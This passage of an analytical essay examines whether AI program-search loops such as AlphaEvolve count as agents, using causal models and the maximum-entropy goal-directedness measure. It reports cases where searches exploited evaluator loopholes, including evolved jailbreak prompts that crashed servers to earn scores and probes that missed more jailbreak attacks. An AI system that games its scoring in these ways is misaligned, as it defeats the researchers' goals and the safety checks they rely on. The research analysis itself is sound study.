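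Researchers can close loopholes they foresee. In the touching cylinders problem, two nearly parallel cylinders could have met extremely far away, where rounding errors might make a near miss look like contact. Georgiev and colleagues therefore required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. In another problem, they measured the size of a polynomial at a limited number of points on a circle during the search and checked the results at more points afterwards.

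A stricter check can instead rule out valid solutions. In a problem about how many times a set of points and a set of lines can meet, ordinary computer arithmetic can't always determine whether a point lies exactly on a line. To make the check exact, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slopes and intercepts were fractions. Some valid arrangements can't be built from such points and lines, so the loop could no longer find them.

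None of these sources reports how often loopholes appeared, and papers are more likely to report a striking exploit than an uneventful run. The sources are therefore weak evidence of how often the score and the goal conflict, though they are good evidence that a search will follow the score when that happens.

### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements of the gap. The researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks using a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes a request. Running a probe takes much less computation than asking a second language model to check the request. AlphaEvolve started from an existing probe and generated about 2,500 designs. The score combined error rates on several sets of validation data. It left out attacks disguised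 with known *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and false alarms on very long harmless prompts, although the researchers cared about both.

The table compares the starting probe with two of AlphaEvolve's designs on separate test data. The overall error includes both missing measures and gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

| Test measure | Starting probe | Early design | Final design |
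|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |
| Missed attacks with known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 42.28% | 11.28% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.11% | 1.72% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.88% | 7.79% | 4.76% |

The search improved the probes overall, closing about half the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible performance. But both measures left out of the score got worse. The rise in false alarms may be acceptable, since the starting probe avoided them partly by rarely reacting to long prompts, which made it miss most of the attacks in them. The jailbreak results are harder to justify, because the early design missed more than 40% of these attacks and the score did not penalize those misses.

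The improvement on test data was also smaller than the improvement in the score had suggested. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of this gap to noise. The same design gives different results depending on the random numbers used in training, and a search keeps the designs that get lucky. If all 2,500 designs were equally good and their measured scores followed a bell curve, the best score would still be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. Training each design several times reduces this effect. The part of the gap due to noise is a weaker sign that the goal and the score differ, because it would appear even if the evaluator measured exactly the right thing.

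In a related search, AlphaEvolve wrote prompts for generating jailbreaks, which the researchers needed as test cases. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success. Some evolved prompts earned high scores by producing jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the language model. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the evaluator to count a missing response as a failure.

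### Changing the goal and the check separately

That repair changed the written check but not the researchers' goal. A complete test would also change the goal without changing the check.

In the example of the function that must not be negative, suppose the search can find two programs. One produces a function that is positive everywhere and has a value of 8 on the quantity the researchers want to maximise. The other produces a function that has a value of 10 but is negative between the eleven test points. A program that breaks the rules gets 0. The goal can require the function to be non-negative everywhere or only at the test points, which might be all that matters if the function describes eleven physical sensors. The written check can also enforce either requirement.

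| What the researchers want | What the evaluator checks | Program returned | Value for the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | Eleven points | Exploits the gaps | 0 |
| Never negative | Everywhere | Honest | 8 |
| Not negative at eleven points | Eleven points | Exploits the gaps | 10 |
| Not negative at eleven points | Everywhere | Honest | 8 |

Let G be how well the program meets the researchers' goal. The returned program changes when the check changes but never when the goal does, so there is an edge S̃ → P̃ but no edge G̃ → P̃, and G can't be the utility. If the program also doesn't respond to constant evaluators, as the second condition requires, the score S is the utility.

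In the second and third rows, as in most successful searches, the goal and the check agree, so someone who saw only those rows could believe the loop was pursuing the researchers' goal. The first row distinguishes the two explanations because the program does well on the check and fails the goal. The fourth row does so less obviously, because the loop passes over a program the researchers would have preferred.

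The goal could also affect the loop through the prompt, if the prompt describes it. A language model told that the function must be positive everywhere might avoid writing the second program even when the evaluator would accept it. An experimenter who changes the goal should therefore run the test once with the old prompt and once with one that describes the new goal.

A proposer that tries to solve the intended task would help only to a limited extent, because the selector favors programs that exploit the gaps. If the proposer exploited them in only 1% of its proposals, a search with 500 independent proposals would still have a 99.3% chance of containing at least one such program. The selector would then return it, because it scores 10 and the program that does not exploit the gaps scores 8.

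### Does a fixed evaluator keep the system narrow?

These results suggest that a search loop with a fixed evaluator is a narrow system, even if its language model can write almost any program. The selector can't favour a program for a quality that doesn't affect its score, and the loop can't adapt to changes that affect neither the scores nor the prompt. A more capable proposer will find programs that score higher on the same measure, including ones nobody would have thought of. On this view, adding a general language model makes the loop more effective at its one task but gives it no other aims.

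According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), AlphaEvolve explores constructions while the evaluator keeps "the meaning of success fixed". Mathematicians must still ensure that the scores reflect the mathematics they care about, interpret the results and prove the theorems. Georgiev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AlphaEvolve was mainly useful for constructing objects with good numerical properties, and was not a general-purpose solver for mathematical problems.

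In Google DeepMind's May 2026 progress report, the AlphaEvolve team calls the system general-purpose and lists applications from correcting errors in DNA sequencing to planning delivery routes. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* also uses the term.

The two descriptions are compatible because the narrow one is about a single run and the other is about the method. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* illustrates the method with a program that proposes the centres of circles and a checker that returns their radius, and notes that nothing in the loop is specific to geometry. With a different checker, the same loop would work on a different problem. Even for a single run, there are three replies to the argument for narrowness.

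#### What the evaluator can read

An evaluator whose code is fixed can still respond to many things in the world. One that times programs on a chip makes the loop sensitive to the chip, and one that runs trials on people makes it sensitive to their reactions. A score based on a company's total profit would respond to customers, competitors and the weather, though its code might be one line long. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better when one experiment covered a family of related problems, such as arrangements of different numbers of points in different dimensions. How narrow a run is depends on what affects the score, which is hard to judge from the length or permanence of the code.

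Engineers may not know everything that affects the score. The evaluator for jailbreaks was supposed to measure whether an attack worked, but its score also depended on whether a server stayed up. The search had a narrow target but still disrupted machines unrelated to the task. Because a narrow score doesn't limit a search's effects, someone who wants to limit them needs to restrict what candidate programs can reach.

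#### What the proposer brings with it

The evaluator can rank only the programs that the proposer gives it. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only that a hidden scoring function had something to do with number theory, and asked it to guess the general form of the solution from its best result so far. The programs came to use the Möbius function, which was central to the problem. This function gives each whole number a value of 1, −1 or 0 depending on its prime factors. The programs' best score, 0.938, was below the best known result. The idea of using the Möbius function presumably came from the language model's training, since the evaluator returned only scores.

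The proposer also gives programs qualities that the evaluator doesn't score. Late in the search for probes, the best programs contained odd comments about ideas like "Holographic Attention", and Kramár and colleagues suspect that a prompt asking for crazy ideas caused them. Comments do no harm, but other unscored qualities might. If 90% of the programs a model proposed had a security flaw unrelated to the score, about 90% of the programs the search returned would have it too.

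This reply shows that the returned programs can contain much more than the score requires. It doesn't show that the loop has wider aims, because the loop would not adapt if the consequences of the flaw changed. The argument still holds for what the loop pursues, but not for what its programs will do. A proposer that trains on the score, or infers the researchers' goal from the prompt, needs a separate test.

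#### Who can change the evaluator

The evaluator's owner can give the loop a new target in minutes by editing the evaluator, so the goals of a system that includes the owner are as broad as the owner's interests. Anyone else who gains access to the evaluator file can redirect the search in the same way, and that access is more useful when the proposer is more capable.

The loop itself might also gain some control, because even candidate programs that can't edit the evaluator may be able to affect the conditions it runs under, as the jailbreaks that crashed the servers did. Gorantala and colleagues run each candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can affect, and the evaluator rejects candidates that would weaken the encryption below a standard level of security. A human reviewer can then catch problems that the evaluator misses by considering what the program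 will do in use.

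## Whether the verdict depends on the modeller, and a graded alternative

The two-variable model of a search loop contains an agent, but the four-variable model of the same software does not. This suggests that whoever draws the graph decides whether the software contains an agent. Kenton and colleagues partly agree. They call the choice of variables a *frame* and accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on it.

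### Three models of one thermometer

Their example is again the thermometer, with variables for the blueprint (B), the thermometer that builders make from it (T) and whether its reading is correct (C). Three modellers study the same events but include different variables.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| T and C | Thermometer | Correct reading |
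| B and T | Blueprint | Thermometer |

A new temperature scale would lead to a different blueprint and so to a different thermometer. The first modeller treats this as a change in the mechanism of B. The second has no variable for the blueprint, so they treat it as a change in the mechanism of T.

The two models don't contradict each other, because T̃ means something different in each. In the first, it is the fixed rule by which builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer, while in the second it is the probability of each kind of thermometer. In general, when a model omits a decision, the variables that the decision directly affects are labelled decisions instead.

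As in the thermometer example, the mechanism of the returned program means something different in each of the two models of the search loop. But the thermometer is an easier case, since all three modellers find one agent and disagree only about where to put the labels. Modellers of the search loop would disagree about whether there is an agent at all.

### Four ways to depend on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices that the system does not settle. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and steers towards them by adapting what it does. They argue that each of these four parts requires such a choice.

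They illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick can treat it as part of the body or as part of the outside world, depending on the activity. Similarly, a boundary around a learning program could include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. In a search loop, it could include the language model alone, the model and the database, or the engineers as well.

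The second part distinguishes a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Here Abel and colleagues rely on the causal definition and its dependence on the choice of variables. They claim that some systems contain an agent under one plausible choice of variables and none under another, but they don't work through a case. The search loop is such a case, so it supports their claim better than the thermometer, the example available to them, which contains an agent under every choice.

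Goals are hard to pin down because almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a constant utility fits any rule, so a model that uses one makes no false predictions but no informative ones either. Someone therefore has to say which goals are meaningful. The causal definition does this by requiring the rule to respond when the utility's mechanism changes, which excludes the rock.

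Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule counts. This is the disagreement about the selector, which returns different programs when the scores change but always uses the same rule.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical. They have no formal proof, no mathematical definition of a frame and no principle for choosing one. They also call the choices arbitrary, which I don't think their argument shows.

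Speed also depends on the frame of reference, since a passenger sitting still on a train is moving relative to the ground. But a speedometer reading isn't arbitrary, because speed has a definite value once the frame is fixed.

There is no general formula for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another. The closest substitute is Jørgensen and colleagues' test for a valid abstraction. To choose between models of a search loop, an engineer can list the changes that might happen and apply this test.

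### What creates an agent when a model gets simpler

Zachary Kenton's expectation was that simplifying a model might change the number of agents but not whether there were any. The mouse on the ice fits this for small simplifications. Its model has three object-level variables, the direction D, the landing square X and the cheese U, and the agent survives the loss of any one of them:

- Without U, the mouse still responds to the ice, and X becomes the utility.
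- Without X, D is still the decision and U the utility.
- Without D, the square where the mouse lands still responds to where the cheese tends to be, so X becomes the decision.

If the modeller leaves out two variables, only one mechanism remains and it has nothing to respond to, so the model no longer contains an agent. The expectation therefore holds only if the model has a minimum of detail. This matches Kenton and colleagues' condition that the model must include the utility or a variable on the causal path to it.

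The search loop is a harder case because simplification adds an agent, though leaving out a variable is not enough to add one. Suppose a modeller removes the search scores S from the four-variable model, so that the selector seems to choose directly from the candidates. Reversing only the final judgment J still leaves program 3 as the most common result in the best-of-three example. Nothing responds to J̃, so the model still has no agent.

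The agent appears only when the modeller also says that the search evaluator and the final judgment always change together, so that one intervention replaces both. Likewise, in the two-round loop, the proposals became a decision only after the modeller merged the two rounds' evaluators.

In these examples, dropping variables can move or hide an agent, and tying mechanisms together can create one. This is a pattern in a few small models, not a theorem, and Jørgensen and colleagues leave a theory of when collective agency emerges to future work. But the pattern gives the modeller less freedom in choosing the frame, because anyone can check whether two parts of a loop use the same evaluator file.

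### Which variables are mechanisms

A modeller also has to decide which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues argue in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) that this choice is arbitrary. In their example, a mouse observes whether the cheese is on its left or its right, then moves towards it or away from it. A graph of this can have three ordinary variables: the location of the cheese, the mouse's movement and whether the mouse gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms find no agent in that graph, but they find one if the modeller redraws it with mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues consider the two graphs essentially the same causal model, so the different results must come from the labels.

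Ryan Carey's doubt about whether physical systems come with such a division supports the same view. Roman Leventov went further in an online critique, arguing that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it directly and people know it only through the variable it governs. Leventov also thought some arrows should point the other way, from ordinary variables to mechanisms, because a mouse learns how the world works by watching what happens.

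Tom Everitt valued the work mainly for clarifying concepts and did not claim to have an algorithm that could list all the agents in an environment. In Everitt's view, it is enough that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this gives claims about agents a definite meaning even when nobody runs it.

That reply leaves the modeller to divide up the variables, but the repeated game in Kenton and colleagues' appendix divides them into those that can vary between runs and those that stay the same across many runs.

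By this method, the two graphs of the mouse describe different experiments. In one, the cheese moves between runs and the mouse can see where it is. In the other, something about the set-up changes for many runs, and the mouse has time to learn. A mouse with an inborn habit of following its nose would do well in the first experiment, but it would fail the second if the smell began to come from the side without the cheese. The labels record when a change happens relative to learning, which the equations alone do not show.

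The method doesn't help with an event that happens only once, so the objection still has some force there. It is weaker for program search, where the evaluator's file actually exists. A language model's rule for writing programs is less visible, because experimenters know it mainly from samples, but they can still replace the model with another. Leventov's point about the arrows fairly describes a search loop before the modeller merges its rounds.

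### Sorting a list

Another objection is that the causal test for agency is too easy to pass. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss sorting, but their definitions apply to it. Suppose a spreadsheet lists programs 0 to 3, one per row, with a formula that scores each program and a command that sorts the rows by score. Let P be the program in the top row and S its score.

Reversing the formula moves program 0 to the top, so P̃ responds to S̃. If the formula gives every program a score of 0, or every program a score of 3, a spreadsheet that keeps tied rows in their original order leaves the same program at the top in both cases. Both conditions for a terminal edge therefore hold, and Algorithm 2 labels the top row as a decision and its score as a utility.

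A ball in a valley can also pass if the modeller records only where it stops and the height of the ground there. It failed earlier because its laws of motion stay the same when someone reshapes the valley, but reshaping the valley does change where the ball tends to stop. If the ground is completely flat, the ball stays where someone put it, whether the ground is at sea level or three metres higher. In this frame, the resting place is a decision and the height is a utility, with lower ground being better.

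Theorem 1 does not help here, because applying its Assumption 4 requires already knowing that the ball isn't deciding anything. A more detailed model would remove both agents, but it would also remove bandit algorithms.

It seems better to accept the labels and recognise how little they imply. The test shows that one variable changes because of its effect on another, but not how many kinds of change the system can adapt to. A spreadsheet and a search loop differ in that respect. If a new evaluator rewards programs that aren't in the spreadsheet, sorting can only find the best of the existing rows, whereas a search loop may write a new program. Leventov suggested "consequentialist" as a less loaded word than "agent" for what the definition identifies. That word would raise fewer expectations of the spreadsheet, though few people would apply either word to the ball.

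### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), builds on Dennett's intentional stance by calculating how well a goal predicts what a system does. It needs no mechanism variables. The calculation has three steps:

1. Pick a variable that might be a decision and a utility that it might be optimising.
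2. For each average utility that the decision could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Together, these policies represent every level of competence at pursuing the goal.
3. Find the policy in this set that best predicts the actual behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than a uniform guess.

For a single choice among n options, where option d has expected utility U(d), the policies in step 2 have the form

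π_β(d) = e^(βU(d)) / Σ e^(βU(d′)),

where the sum runs over all the options d′. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option becomes more likely, and negative values favour the worst. If the system actually chooses option d with probability π(d), then

MEG = max over β of Σ π(d) [log π_β(d) − log(1/n)].

With natural logarithms, the unit is called a *nat*. MEG is 0 for a system that chooses uniformly at random, and its maximum, log n, for one that always takes a uniquely best option.

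MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction has β = log 2, which also gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so MEG is 0.19 out of a possible 0.69.

#### Values for the search loop

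The same calculation works for the returned program in the best-of-three example, with the score as the utility. The best β is about 0.915, the value that gives the same average score as the loop, 2.44.

| Program | Actual chance | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.578 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.246 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.040 |

The average log probability of this prediction is −1.00, compared with −1.39 for a uniform guess. MEG is therefore about 0.39 nats out of a possible 1.39. MEG rises with the number of programs the loop draws, from 0 with one draw to about 1.16 with ten.

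For the selector, the choice is between three slots, each of which holds a candidate. Slots are better than programs here because the selector can return only a program that it has received, and Kenton and colleagues advise against variables where one value rules out a value of another. Of the 64 possible sets of draws, 42 have a single best slot, 18 have two tied for best and 4 have all three tied. The selector always picks one of the best slots at random, so

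MEG = log 3 − (18 log 2 + 4 log 3)/64 ≈ 0.84,

out of a possible 1.10. The proposer draws uniformly, so its MEG is 0.

By these values, most of the goal-directedness is in the selector, which the causal test labelled as a chance node in the four-variable model. MEG measures how the selector uses the scores it reads, whether or not its rule could ever change.

MEG also works with a minimum standard, even though adding one made the loop fail the causal test's second condition. With the standard set at 2 and a score of 1.5 for returning nothing, as before, MEG is about 0.57 out of a maximum of 1.61, a larger share than without the standard.

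### A positive score without adaptation

A proposer can have positive MEG just by favouring good programs. Suppose it writes programs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with fixed probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Its MEG is about 0.10, although it never responds to anything. If the engineer reverses the evaluator, the proposer's probabilities and MEG stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility by any number except zero, including −1, leaves MEG unchanged, since a system that reliably does badly is as predictable as one that reliably does well. They note that a modeller could instead assign negative MEG to systems that perform worse than chance.

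The spreadsheet always puts the best of the four programs at the top, so it scores the full 1.39 nats, over three times as much as the search loop. A graded measure therefore does not answer the objection that the causal test counts too many things as agents.

MacDermott and colleagues think MEG's main drawback is that it depends on the conditions under observation, and suggest that applying it to data from interventions might help. A simple way to do this for a search loop is to toss a coin before each run to choose between the original evaluator and the reversed one, and to include the result in the causal model as an ordinary variable. MEG then has to use one value of β to predict the behaviour under both evaluators.

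| System | MEG with the original evaluator | MEG when a coin chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that sorts all four programs | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Best-of-three loop | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Lottery with the loop's original probabilities | 0.39 | 0 |
| Proposer with fixed habits | 0.10 | 0 |
| Proposals in round 2 of the two-round loop | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uniform proposer | 0 | 0 |

The lottery does well under one evaluator and equally badly under the other, so no value of β predicts it better than a uniform guess. With a single evaluator, the proposer with fixed habits had a higher value than the proposals that adapt. With the coin, the proposals that adapt have the higher value, as they should.

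The same experiment works for the final judgment. If the coin reverses J and leaves the search scores unchanged, the fixed selector falls from 0.84 to 0, while a selector that has information about how J works and adapts to it stays at 0.84. This result agrees with the causal verdict on the selector. It requires the experimenter to intervene, but not to label any mechanisms.

### The limits of MEG

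MEG depends on the choice of variables as much as the causal test does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. MEG also depends on how much detail the variables record. If an experimenter records only whether the returned program is in the better half (programs 2 and 3) or the worse half, the best-of-three loop scores 0.32 out of a possible 0.69. That is 46% of the maximum, up from 28%, although the loop itself has not changed.

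MEG is lower when the goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for the best policy towards goals of different sizes in a grid with a cliff along one edge. It was 37.8 when the goal covered one square, and between 16.8 and 21.4 when it covered two to four squares. Many policies reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it. Similarly, if programs 1, 2 and 3 all received the top score, the best-of-three loop would return a top-scoring program in 63 runs out of 64, but its MEG would be only 0.22.

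MEG can also fail to separate a means from an end. Under the causal test, running time on a chip was only a means to a high score. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects one variable only through another, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one, provided the utility can be any function of the variable in question. Under MEG, the loop is therefore at least as goal-directed towards running time as towards the score.

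Two nearly identical policies can get very different values if one early choice leads them to different parts of an environment. A search loop has many such early choices, because the programs it keeps in the first rounds influence what it tries later.

Calculating MEG requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to be intractable for many large problems. When the utility function is unknown and a neural network represents the possible utility functions, their algorithm gives only a lower bound on MEG.

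The uniform guess has a further problem with real programs. If only one in a billion random texts is a program that runs, a proposer whose programs always run would get 20.7 nats for that alone, far more than any difference due to the evaluator. A better baseline would be a language model that writes programs without knowing the scores, but the result would no longer be MEG as defined.

### Other measures and later criticism

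Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese. All behaviour there gets a MEG of 0, but 0 is also the highest possible value in that grid, so the result doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. Similarly, a search with a constant evaluator gets a MEG of 0 however hard it searches, and this doesn't show that it isn't pursuing a goal.

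They also ask how precisely anyone can specify a goal. A mouse that heads for some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. For a search loop, an experimenter can often separate two candidate goals by building evaluators that reward one and not the other. Rajcic and Søgaard still have a good case when no available experiment can test the distinction.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it, which might keep the verdict from depending on the modeller. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence against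 looking inside systems in general, because the experiment used only raw weights and very simple tasks.

Others still consider the internal approach promising. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for goal-related information inside language model agents, without assuming a particular reward. It notes that behavioural experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent behaves optimally and that the observer can design the environment. With a search loop, an engineer can easily design the environment, but optimal behaviour is much less likely.

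*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) relaxes that assumption by comparing an agent's performance with what its own capabilities allow. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. When building towers from blocks, a model that is bad at measuring could still score 1 if it did the best it could.

If the scale is linear between those two points, the best-of-three selector scores 1, even though its MEG is below the maximum. It averages 2.44, the highest average possible with three draws, while choosing a candidate at random would average 1.50. If the final judgment reverses and the selector doesn't adapt, its average falls to 0.56 and its score to −1, whereas an adaptive selector would still score 1.

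Jørgensen and colleagues extend the causal approach in two ways that are relevant to the choice of frame. First, they treat a utility as a function of variables in the model instead of as a separate variable. Two agents can then have opposite goals for the same variable, as when one wants as many bicycles as possible and the other wants as few as possible. This would help with programs that evolve against each other, which Algorithm 2 wrongly combines into one agent if they share a score variable.

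Second, they measure how well a frame predicts. In their voting simulation, treating each country as one agent worked well under median voting and even better under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people pay for the costs their votes impose on others. Under that mechanism, it reduced the prediction error by 95%.

The same comparison can grade the two-variable model of a search loop, which predicts well until someone changes only the final judgment.
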